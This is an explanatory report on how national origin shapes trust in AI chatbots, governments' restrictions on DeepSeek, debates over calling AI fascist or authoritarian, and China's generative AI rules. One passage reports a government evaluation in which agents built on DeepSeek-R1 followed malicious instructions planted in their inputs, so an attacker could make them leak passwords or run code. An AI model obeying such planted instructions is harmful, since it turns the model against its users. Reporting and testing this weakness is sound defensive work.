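Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People tended to trust their own government more than the United States or China. But in figures reported by Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government, compared with an international average of 54%.

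Pew's 2026 survey, which reached more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, found support for China that the 2025 survey had missed. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU on AI regulation. The 2025 survey didn't cover any of these places, so the results don't show that anyone there changed their mind.

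Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that general opinion of the two countries has moved in China's favour. Views of political freedom have not shifted to the same extent. Across 36 countries, a median of 39% said that the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26% for China's. More than half said that each government does not respect them (56% for the United States and 58% for China). An American origin is therefore only a modest reassurance about a model's politics to much of the world's public.

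### An American or a Chinese label on the same chatbot

ChatGPT and DeepSeek differ in many ways besides their country of origin, so comparing people's opinions of them cannot isolate the effect of nationality. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, avoided this problem by changing only the label on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some Americans that it was DiscoveryAI, a new chatbot from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, a new chatbot from a Chinese company.

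The Oslo-based team ran the experiment online in April 2026, with a sample that matched the American population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated one of two statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. The political statement was that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, and the non-political one was that social media makes people stupid. Participants then read a short, flattering description of the chatbot that named its country at least twice, and answered questions about how much they trusted it. Next, they debated the statement with the chatbot for three rounds. The team had given the chatbot each participant's rating and told it to argue the other side. After the debate, participants rated the statement again and said how objective the chatbot had been.

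The chatbot was persuasive, raising the average rating from 25 to 36 on a scale where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side of the argument.

The label affected only one kind of trust. Before the debate, participants gave the chatbot lower scores for "human-like trust", which includes believing that it probably cares about people's well-being, when it was labelled Chinese. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). Trust in the chatbot's competence was almost identical under the two labels.

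The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. A small study can miss a real effect, so Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. They chose 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect they had designed the study to detect, and the data ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037). In a separate Bayes factor analysis, the results were about 12 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one.

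These tests do not rule out a modest effect. Going by the reported statistics, 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points on the 100-point scale, or half the average shift. A Chinese label could therefore have made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive without the tests detecting it. The evidence against an effect is also weaker for the political statement alone, which is the case that matters most for foreign propaganda. There, the equivalence test was inconclusive and the Bayes factor was only 3.5.

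The transcripts mostly support the main result. GPT-5.5, which was not shown the labels, rated the position participants took in each of their 1,209 messages. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side at the same pace under both labels, though more slowly on the political topic. They also conceded points equally often under both labels. Only ten messages insulted the chatbot or its country, four to the American version and six to the Chinese one. Participants may have been slightly angrier with the Chinese chatbot and may have made fewer arguments against it, but both comparisons were inconclusive.

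One possible weakness is that the team dropped 40 of 443 participants because they could not recall the chatbot's name or country. The message counts imply that 181 of the remaining 403 had seen the American label and 222 the Chinese one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 20 attempts. But if the original 443 were divided evenly, nearly all of those dropped had seen the American label, which may be easier to forget because it is domestic. The groups would then no longer be strictly comparable, although it is hard to see why this would hide a large effect.

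The experiment's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Participants had never heard of either brand, whereas DeepSeek has a reputation that people may react to. GPT-4o was polite throughout and argued in a style familiar to Americans. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, as Taiwan or trade would. Three rounds may be too few for suspicion to build. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and contrast their result with earlier work by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that models are less persuasive when people believe the models have a partisan bias. Americans may be more alert to influence from the opposing party than from another country.

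The team concludes that labelling a model's origin may offer little protection against foreign influence. That is a reasonable reading for people already talking to a chatbot, but a label could still work earlier, by discouraging people from opening the app. The experiment could not test this because participants had to talk to whichever chatbot they were given.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China

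Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI tool in the previous three months. Respondents rated DeepSeek slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability, at 3.58 against 3.50 on a five-point scale. The gap was wider, at 3.44 against 3.18, for what the researchers call affective trust, meaning an emotional bond with the system and a belief that it is well-meaning.

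DeepSeek's advantage depended on how respondents felt about their government. The survey asked, for example, whether officials in charge of AI were trustworthy and whether the Party cared about ordinary people. The table shows estimated scores for people one standard deviation below and above the average on these questions.

| Trust in government and Party | Kind of trust in the model | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
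|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Competence and reliability | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Low | Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | Competence and reliability | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| High | Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with little trust in the government rated the two models almost equally, while those with a lot of trust clearly preferred DeepSeek. Both groups had access to the same models, so quality alone cannot explain the pattern. The pattern fits two earlier surveys by Li, which Huang and colleagues cite. In them, people in China and the United States trusted their own government most on global AI governance and the rival government least.

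The size and cause of the effect are uncertain for several reasons. The fieldwork ran from February to April 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 had made the company a source of national pride. The sample skewed young, and many respondents were students. In the printed questionnaire, some questions about the Party and government come before those about the models, which may have made respondents think about patriotism. Some may have been reluctant to criticise the Party, even in an anonymous online survey. ChatGPT is also harder to access from China, which could make people less attached to it whatever they think of its origin.

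Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government see a Chinese model's restrictions as protection. This is plausible, but they did not ask respondents about filtering or refusals, so respondents may have approved of the restrictions, accepted them as normal, or never encountered them.

### When models judge people by nationality

Language models can also rate a statement differently depending on its author's nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Their ratings were very similar when no author was named, but all four gave lower ratings when the same statements were attributed to a Chinese person, and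 DeepSeek's ratings fell the most.

DeepSeek's model comes from China, yet it marked down Chinese authors, so a model does not necessarily side with its own country. Models from different countries may learn similar associations from overlapping training data, or a model may interpret a statement differently depending on who is said to have made it, much as a person might. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The result matters most when companies use models to grade essays, screen job applicants or moderate comments, because a name or nationality could then affect the outcome.

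### What governments restrict, and what they say they fear

Governments have given three main reasons for restricting foreign models. The first is that the developer may store what users type in a country whose government can demand it. The second is security, including leaks from official computers, weaknesses in the software and dependence on a supplier that could become hostile. The third is that the model may censor political content or spread propaganda.

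DeepSeek's app set off a wave of restrictions in early 2025, and they rested mainly on the first two.

| Government | Action | Main stated fear |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Data access |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | The digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek | Data access and security |
| Australia, February 2025 | The Home Affairs department ordered DeepSeek off government systems and devices | Security, chiefly through data access |
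| New York State, February 2025 | The governor banned DeepSeek from government devices and networks | Data access, with censorship also mentioned |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's recommendation | Data access |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The government barred DeepSeek from public administration | Data access and security |

Italy and South Korea objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data. The Italian authority acted after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. South Korea allowed new downloads again in April 2025, after the company had made changes, which suggests that the model's Chinese origin was not in itself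 the objection.

Australia's order was closer to a judgement about the country. It warned that a foreign government could demand the data DeepSeek collects, under directions that conflict with Australian law. Changing DeepSeek's privacy policy would not remove that risk as long as the company stores the data in China. The home affairs minister nevertheless described the government's approach as "country-agnostic". That is right in principle, because the test could apply to services from any state with similar powers, but a service based in China can hardly pass it.

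New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, came closest to objecting to a model's politics when she banned DeepSeek from government devices, citing concerns about foreign government surveillance and censorship. New Yorkers could still use it on their own devices. Restricting only civil servants makes sense for protecting official secrets, but it would have been a strange way to deal with political content if that had been the main fear.

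These measures dealt mainly with a service that sends users' text to its developer. They do not settle how to treat the same developer's open weights. When an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, what users type need not leave the country, so the data-access argument largely no longer applies. The model still has any political slant from its training and any security flaws.

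The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined open-weight models. The Republican chairmen called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Their main stated fears are security and dependence, which still apply when a Chinese model runs on American computers.

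Some evidence supports the security concern. CAISI reported in September 2025 that AI agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. An attacker could use this weakness to make an agent leak passwords or run harmful code. The weakness looks like poor protection rather than sabotage, and a buyer could test for it in a model from any country. A deliberate back door would be harder to find, which is the better argument for a rule based on origin in a power station or a defence contract. The same rule would bring much less benefit in a travel company's customer service.

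The dependence argument concerns access to later versions, since Beijing cannot switch off weights that a company already holds. If China withheld the next version, a company that had built its products around one family of models would have to switch or fall behind. The chairmen's support for American open models addresses this dependence without requiring proof that a Chinese model is dangerous.

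China restricts foreign chatbots much more broadly, blocking ChatGPT for the general public and not only for officials. The authorities rarely explain why they block a site, but political content is the clearest motive. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told large technology companies, including Tencent and Ant Group, not to offer access to ChatGPT, amid alarm in Beijing about its uncensored answers. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also let regulators order technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law, including its content rules.

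American companies keep Chinese users out as well. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from connecting to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, arguing that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. When a Chinese user cannot open an American chatbot, the Chinese government, the American developer or both may be blocking access. Huang and colleagues note that highly educated people in China still commonly reach foreign models through virtual private networks and unofficial copies of the service.

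## Who is meant when AI is called fascist or authoritarian?

Writers who call AI fascist mostly mean American technology companies and their ties to President Trump's administration. US officials and American developers more often use "authoritarian", and they mean Chinese companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Trump's White House has separately alleged that American models carried a "woke" ideology. Several frequent targets, including the data-software company Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, don't develop a leading language model, so even a true accusation against them can be little evidence of how ChatGPT or DeepSeek answers a question.

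### Money and ownership

Fuchs makes the most detailed case about companies. He treats fascism as one form that capitalism can take, usually in a crisis. He argues that companies have no lasting loyalty to any political system, so some of the dominant industries move towards a far-right movement once it grows strong. German industrialists did so when they paid the Nazi party's debts in 1932. The digital industry is one of the dominant industries today, and Fuchs thinks its leaders favour Trump because they expect him to free them from regulation. He calls the result authoritarian digital capitalism and considers its boundary with digital fascism fluid.

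His evidence is mostly donations and public praise. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, gave about $287.5 million of the $1.45 billion that committees supporting Trump received in the 2024 campaign. Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Perplexity and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. At a White House dinner that September, Altman thanked Trump for being a "pro-business, pro-innovation president", and Google's Sundar Pichai thanked him for his leadership.

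The same figures show the limits of the argument. Communication and digital donors supplied 11.8% of the inauguration money, compared with 30.1% from finance, insurance and property and 15% from energy and transport. Fuchs acknowledges that digital companies are neither Trump's main supporters nor his only ones. Anthropic is not on his list of million-dollar digital donors. For companies of this size, $1 million is also a small amount to spend on a new president's goodwill, whatever they think of his politics. Fuchs accepts that only some of these executives are convinced authoritarians, but argues that anyone who supports authoritarians actively takes part in authoritarianism. That is a moral judgement about executives, and it does not imply that Gemini's answers changed after Google made its donation.

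Fuchs also rejects two claims that other critics make or imply: that communication technologies are inherently fascist, democratic or socialist, and that fascism is a purely Western danger. He argues that fascism can arise wherever capitalism exists, and he sees "fascist potentials" in Russia and in China's state capitalism. He warns that restricting the word to the West can help to whitewash authoritarian systems elsewhere.

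Other critics name a similar group of companies. *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. It wrongly describes Microsoft, which was a large investor in OpenAI, as its owner and controller. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, says opponents of "tech oligarchy, and rising authoritarianism" must take on the AI industry, but adds that the industry's path is not the only one available. On that view, different owners and rules could produce a different kind of AI.

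### Soft control and hard power

In *Technofascism*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) compares digital technologies, their governance and the politics around them with classic accounts of fascism and totalitarianism, and concludes that they share important features. He explains this more plainly in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an interview by Hulstaert (2026) for the Belgian magazine Knack. He argues that private companies, as well as states, now monitor and steer people, that social media stirs up hostility between groups, and that propaganda has become more targeted and harder to see. People also hand decisions to machines, he says, which gives the machines the authority that bureaucracies once had. He also sees closer ties between technology companies and political leaders, and a new militarism in companies such as Palantir.

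Coeckelbergh's main examples are American. He criticises Altman for shaping society's future without democratic control, and he cites US immigration enforcement, which relies increasingly on AI with little transparency. He does not consider Anthropic the ethical exception, even though it refused the Pentagon full access to its technology. He says that armed forces had already used that technology to select targets and that Anthropic had trained on his books without permission. He mentions China only briefly, as representing an authoritarian model.

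Coeckelbergh's boldest claim is that technofascism needs no open coercion. He follows Herbert Marcuse, the philosopher who argued in the 1960s that consumer capitalism creates false needs, and thinks that pleasure, convenience and automation can discipline people who believe they are choosing freely. This may be a serious problem, but it does not meet Paxton's and Fuchs's definitions of fascism, in which violence is central. Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that he uses the word as rhetoric to wake people up, and that he does not believe technology leads automatically to any particular outcome.

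Coeckelbergh's case against Palantir involves violence. On 18 April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. In *Palantir's social media manifesto is a blueprint for technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) describes the post as openly hostile to liberal democracy. He finds in it a glorification of strength and the nation, the subordination of citizens to the state, and a merging of corporate and state power.

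Naked Capitalism (2026) reproduced several of the points. One is that "free and democratic societies" need hard power, which in this century "will be built on software". Another is that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the country help with its defence. Taken literally, these two points are arguments for arming democracies, and many people who are not fascists agree with them. Coeckelbergh also finds calls for conscription and the ranking of some cultures above others, which are harder to defend in this way. Even so, his conclusion depends partly on what he calls the post's subtext.

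His complaint about accountability is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how one reads the post. Palantir sells software for surveillance and military targeting, voters cannot remove its executives, and governments may find it hard to stop using systems they have built their work around. Besides the Trump administration, Coeckelbergh lists Israel, law enforcement in the EU and Britain, and Britain's National Health Service as users. Palantir's products mainly combine a customer's data, but they can also run other companies' language models. A developer that permits such use of its model shares responsibility for it, whatever the model would tell the public about politics.

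### Automated government

In *The New Fascism Is Here*, the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff focuses more on what happens inside a state than on who pays politicians. He starts from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk set about cutting the American civil service in early 2025. He argues that Musk bypassed ordinary politics to take control of the administration, using "surprise, intimidation and hacker tactics" (quoted in re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*). In his account, data analysis and AI then make it possible to replace the rule of law with a smaller administration based on automation and pre-emption (acting on predictions of what people will do). Mühlhoff calls this fascism, though he grants that it looks different from historical fascism in many respects.

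Mühlhoff expanded the argument in a short German book, first published in July 2025. In *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, he lists a prize from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, 50 weeks on a bestseller list and an English edition due in November 2026. In its summary, the publisher accuses Trump and Musk of dismissing public employees to build an "AI state", and says that talk of salvation or annihilation through AI distracts people from the harm the industry is already doing. re:publica, the Berlin conference where he presented the book, also mentions the industry's support for the AfD, a far-right German party.

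Mühlhoff's central worry is reasonable, because a civil servant can refuse an unlawful instruction or report it to a journalist, and the software that replaces her usually does neither. But his account of DOGE is too simple. He writes that Trump appointed Musk to head it by executive order, yet the order did not name Musk, and a White House official later told a court that Musk was not its administrator. Judges blocked some of DOGE's access to government records in 2025 and the Supreme Court permitted some of it, so the law still constrained the project, though less than its opponents wanted. The harm Mühlhoff describes would be the same if DOGE had used Alibaba's Qwen.

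A version of this argument predates ChatGPT. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an essay adapted from McQuillan's book *Resisting AI*, begins with how machine learning sorts people. A program reduces a complicated life to a score, and anyone on the wrong side of a threshold may lose a benefit, a booking or a prescription, often without being able to find out why. McQuillan compares such decisions, which have the force of law without being law, to a "state of exception", the suspension of law in an emergency. Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party, held that the sovereign has the power to declare one.

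Governments that are short of money can use such sorting to ration services. McQuillan expects the systems to spread and to mark some people as expendable. He fears that in a severe enough crisis, the systems could serve a new eugenics.

His examples come from several countries and from both companies and states. They include the British government's 2017 plan to automate its work, the EU's security systems, Amazon's warehouses and PredPol, a program that forecasts crime for American police. NarxCare, an American database, scored patients on their risk of misusing opioids and sometimes counted drugs prescribed for their pets. Airbnb scored guests partly on their associates. House Republicans have since criticised Airbnb for using Chinese models, so it features in both kinds of accusation.

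McQuillan says AI has an "inbuilt tendency" towards these exceptions, but his main example, the American no-fly list, weakens the case that the tendency is inbuilt. The list keeps people off aeroplanes on undisclosed suspicion. Officials could run such a list without machine learning, which would mainly make it larger and its reasons harder to explain. In another of his examples, ShotSpotter, microphones and software detect possible gunshots in American cities, but a human analyst decides whether to send the police. A state that gave people the reasons for a decision and a quick appeal would remove much of the danger without changing the software. McQuillan has identified exceptions that AI makes easier for any government to impose, including a democratic one.

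### Is the technology itself fascist?

The arguments so far concern particular owners and uses. Jürgen Geuter, a German technology critic who writes as "tante", goes further in his 2026 essay *AI as a Fascist Artifact*. He relies on a distinction that the American political theorist Langdon Winner drew in 1980, in an essay titled *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*

Winner described two ways in which a technology can be political. In the first, someone designs or arranges it to serve a political purpose, although the same technology could be designed without that purpose. His example was the low overpasses that Robert Moses built on the roads to Long Island's beaches, which kept out buses and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, noting that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, but the idea does not depend on it.

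In the second, the technology requires a certain political order to work at all. Winner's clearest case was the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. You On AI Field Guide's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* explains that the requirement holds whatever the ideology of the society using the technology. Winner also allowed for a weaker version, in which a technology is strongly compatible with a political order without requiring it.

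Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, replied to Geuter in *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, on his blog flyingpenguin. By his account, Geuter puts AI in the same class as the bomb. Together with a passage of the essay that OSnews quotes, his reply gives the main steps of the argument:

1. The purpose of a system is what it does, a maxim of the British management theorist Stafford Beer.
2. Palantir markets AI for decisions about whom to kill, the investor Marc Andreessen demands freedom from regulation, and image models reproduce the racism in their training data.
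3. AI replaces truth with what a "tech elite" wants it to be, much as fascism replaces debate with belief in the leader.
4. These results show what AI is for, so AI is fascist in itself and not only when someone misuses it.

The argument is weakest at the move to the fourth step. If AI is like the bomb, every working model must bring fascist politics with it, including models from the French company Mistral and Switzerland's public universities, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Geuter's examples, Palantir and Andreessen, are too narrow to support that claim. If the fault lies with owners and uses instead, AI is like the overpasses, and whether the charge is fair depends on whose AI it is.

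Ottenheimer supports the same point with two counterexamples. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss public universities, trained Apertus from scratch on data they had the right to use, and the French company Pleias built its models similarly. A user can run such models on a personal computer without sending anything to the developer. He argues that a finished model no longer depends on the laboratory that built it, unlike the bomb, which always depends on the state.

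Ottenheimer also uses Beer's maxim that a system is what it does to argue against Geuter. Beer designed Cybersyn, a computer system meant to coordinate Chile's nationalised economy under the socialist president Salvador Allende. By Beer's maxim, Cybersyn was socialist because it served a socialist government, and the same machinery could have had different politics under another government. Ottenheimer therefore thinks Geuter cannot consistently admire the maxim and condemn a whole class of technology regardless of who runs it.

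One part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because running a model at home does not change who can afford to make the next one. Ottenheimer observes that the US Army once gave a small nuclear weapon to a crew of three, but that only a vast, secret state programme could manufacture it, so the bomb requires centralised production. Large models need something similar, since training one takes thousands of specialised chips. The Swiss universities, for example, trained Apertus on Alps, their country's national supercomputer.

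But concentrated production does not amount to fascism, since a public university, a private company and a one-party state can all bring enough chips together. *Artificial Intentions* (2026), a paper that applies Winner's theory to AI in government, argues that AI creates a demand for certain kinds of data, expertise, infrastructure and governance, which can deepen the power of private companies over the state. This claim is closer to the weaker version of Winner's theory, and it is a good reason to worry about who controls the chips, in Switzerland as well as in the United States.

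Racist training data may come closest to a fault in the technology itself, because any model that learns from human writing will pick up some human prejudice. Training only on text whose owners have consented, as the Swiss developers tried to do, does not remove this prejudice. Germani and Spitale found a similar bias against Chinese authors in American, Chinese and French models, but such prejudice does not by itself make a model fascist.

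Geuter's defenders could reply that he means AI systems as they exist now, with their present owners, contracts and data centres. *Tech continues to be political*, a February 2025 blog post responding to an essay by Miriam Eric Suzanne, made this narrower charge before Geuter wrote. It criticises "AI as it currently manifests", which it compares to an enclosure movement, the fencing-off of common land, because such AI concentrates power in a handful of vendors. Reading Geuter this way fits Beer's maxim, which is about systems in operation, and makes his charge easier to believe.

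Under the narrower reading, Geuter can no longer put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons. If the problem is who owns AI, different owners could solve it, and the argument no longer supports a campaign to destroy AI. Ottenheimer recommends publicly owned computing and workers' control over how employers use AI. He does not object to calling Palantir fascist, so he and Geuter disagree far more about the technology than about the company.

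Developers' choices in post-training make a language model less neutral than a tool such as a hammer. Winner's first category covers these choices, which differ between developers. Several readers of OSnews, which endorsed Geuter's essay, therefore oversimplified when they said that AI is a tool anyone can use, whether Trump's supporters or Chinese propagandists.

### Arguments from resemblance

Much of this debate is about whether something resembles fascism. In *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke shows how easily the same comparison can be made against AI's critics. He parodied a programmer lamenting that AI has corrupted a once noble craft, then set the parody beside complaints of modern decline by the Italian philosopher Julius Evola, the poet Ezra Pound and Adolf Hitler. The novelist Umberto Eco put the cult of tradition and the rejection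 of modernism first in his list of fascism's features, and Goedecke sees something similar in calls for a return to the days of "real programmers".

Goedecke extends the comparison to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century and whom many opponents of AI admire. One of their letters threatened a workshop for employing women. He sees them as an elite that had lost its standing and wanted it back by force, though he does not call them fascists. He fears that people who think they are fighting pure evil will permit themselves anything, and mentions recent attacks on Altman's home and on the house of a city councillor who had supported data centres.

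Goedecke concedes that none of this refutes the case against AI, and that opposing AI is not inherently fascist. He also admits in a footnote that fascism had a strong pro-technology strand. Fuchs draws on that strand when he likens Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for merging humans and machines to the views of the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who praised racing cars and war in 1909.

Historical fascists both worshipped and denounced machines, so neither loving nor hating AI is good evidence that someone is a fascist. It is better evidence if a company or government does what made fascism dangerous, such as suppressing opponents or using terror against a minority. Readers can at least check Mühlhoff's claims about the rule of law against such actions.

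### The charge against Chinese AI

Critics of Chinese AI have more power to act on their concerns. In April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and altered or suppressed answers to suit the Party. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, told federal officials to check Chinese models for agreement with Party talking points. American developers have made similar charges. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" in a submission to the White House in March 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more careful. He wrote in January 2025 that he did not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, but that they answered to an authoritarian government that had violated human rights.

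The best version of the argument starts from Chinese law, which requires companies to assist the intelligence services and to censor public AI services. Developers comply, and foreign companies adopt their models because the models are cheap and good. This gives the Party some access to foreign users' data and some influence over what those users read.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument. The legal duties are public, and American companies do use Chinese models. The law probably causes those models' refusals, but this is unproven, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. The last step is the weakest, because the Party gains little access or influence when an American company hosts a Chinese model for programming.

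Calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" also goes beyond the public evidence. The company grew out of a hedge fund and belongs largely to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A company that must obey certain state orders is different from one that the state runs, although a user who asks about the 1989 massacre in Beijing may get a censored answer either way. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, so their claims need checking, but the competition is not a reason to dismiss them.

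"Authoritarian" is easier to justify for Chinese AI than "fascist" is for American AI, because few scholars dispute that China's one-party government is authoritarian. But the word describes the government and applies to the model only by extension. OpenAI used "democratic AI" just as loosely for the American alternative. Coeckelbergh criticizes OpenAI itself for being free of democratic control, even though it is based in a democracy.

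Critics on the left could apply their own arguments to China more often. Geuter objects to an elite that replaces truth with what it wants people to believe, and a ruling party that orders companies to do this is at least as good an example. An OSnews reader complained that equating fascism with totalitarian rule is too lenient on communism. The reader has a point, since someone whose only word for such rule is "fascist" may overlook a government that censors in the name of socialism.

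### The "woke AI" charge

The White House has accused American developers of a different kind of political bias. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the models that federal agencies buy. As evidence, it described a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. The order did not name the developer, but the description matches images that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024.

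Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini did produce the pictures, and their slant came from Google's choices. Whether people call those choices an ideology or a clumsy correction for older biases depends on their politics.

Republicans have also suspected the Biden administration of pressing companies to restrict AI's answers. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the administration on the subject. An instruction or threat in those records would be evidence of state influence. Google's explanation for the pictures doesn't involve government pressure, but Trump's order is itself a government attempt to influence models.

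The White House and Geuter both believe that a small group in American technology companies builds its own beliefs into AI, but they disagree about what those beliefs are. Measuring a model's answers would help settle part of that dispute, though not questions about Palantir's contracts or DOGE's dismissals.

### The accusations side by side

| Speaker | Developers or companies meant | Government meant | Mechanism alleged | Evidence that would test it |
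|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geuter, as Ottenheimer and OSnews report him | AI companies in general; Palantir and Andreessen as examples | None in particular | The technology itself concentrates power and replaces truth | Whether capable models can exist under public or dispersed control |
| Coeckelbergh | Palantir, OpenAI, Anthropic | Mainly the United States; also Israel, Britain and EU users | Surveillance, dependence on machines, and companies' power over the state | Contracts, and cases where a public body tried to stop a use |
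| Fuchs | xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz | Trump's; Russia and China as further risks | Companies fund and legitimise authoritarians for profit | Changes in company policy or models that follow political support |
| Mühlhoff | Musk's companies and the wider American industry | Trump's | Automation replaces officials and legal safeguards | Records of what software decided, and whether courts could reverse it |
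| McQuillan | Airbnb, Amazon, NarxCare, ShotSpotter, PredPol | Britain, the United States, the EU | Secret scores exclude people without appeal | Error rates, reasons given and success of appeals, with and without AI |
| Goedecke, against AI's critics | None | None | Nostalgia for a lost craft makes extreme tactics seem acceptable | Whether people who hold such views support or commit violence more often |
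| US officials, OpenAI and Amodei | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | China | Law compels companies to censor and share data | Orders to developers, data flows, and tests of the weights on foreign servers |
| Trump's White House | An unnamed American developer, apparently Google | None in the order; Biden's in Jordan's inquiry | Developers train models to favour diversity over accuracy | Political tests across models, training instructions and official letters |

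## What do Chinese rules require, and how do Chinese models behave?

China requires public AI services to uphold the Communist Party's official values, and companies must assess most chatbots and file them with regulators before launch. Chinese models refuse or distort political questions far more often than American ones, especially when the questions are in Chinese, though the models differ widely between developers. The rules are the most likely cause of this behaviour, but no study has proved it. At least some of DeepSeek's restrictions are in its weights, so they can persist when a foreign company hosts the model.

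### The 2023 rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that enforces them. Article 4 requires companies and users to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, as well as democracy and freedom as the Party understands them.

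The article also lists prohibited content. Some of it, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would be illegal in many democracies. Other items are political, including inciting people to overturn the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the nation's image. Even an accurate account of a massacre could break the rule against harming the nation's image.

Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description broad enough to include most general chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. On this wording, a service offered only outside mainland China is exempt too.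 The Measures are therefore narrower than Pan and Xu's statement that all Chinese models need government approval before release.

Providers also have duties after launch. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If users break the law, the company must act against them, report them and keep the records. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how staff labelled it. The penalties in Article 21 mostly come from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws have no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The worst cases can lead to prosecution.

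Hundreds of companies' services have gone through this process. Pan and Xu cite a count by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) of 238 filings in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia, puts the total at 611 by November 2025. By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, according to the CAC's latest notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps, which connect directly to a filed model, had registered with local offices. Live apps must show users which model they use and its filing or registration number.

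Foreign companies file too. The Chinese financial news site Yicai reported the same totals in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), and alongside that report it carried a headline that Apple had completed a filing for Apple Intelligence on iPads and laptops.

### How companies must test a model's answers

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that turns these general duties into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

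The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern the core socialist values, and the others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. A company checks for them in several steps:
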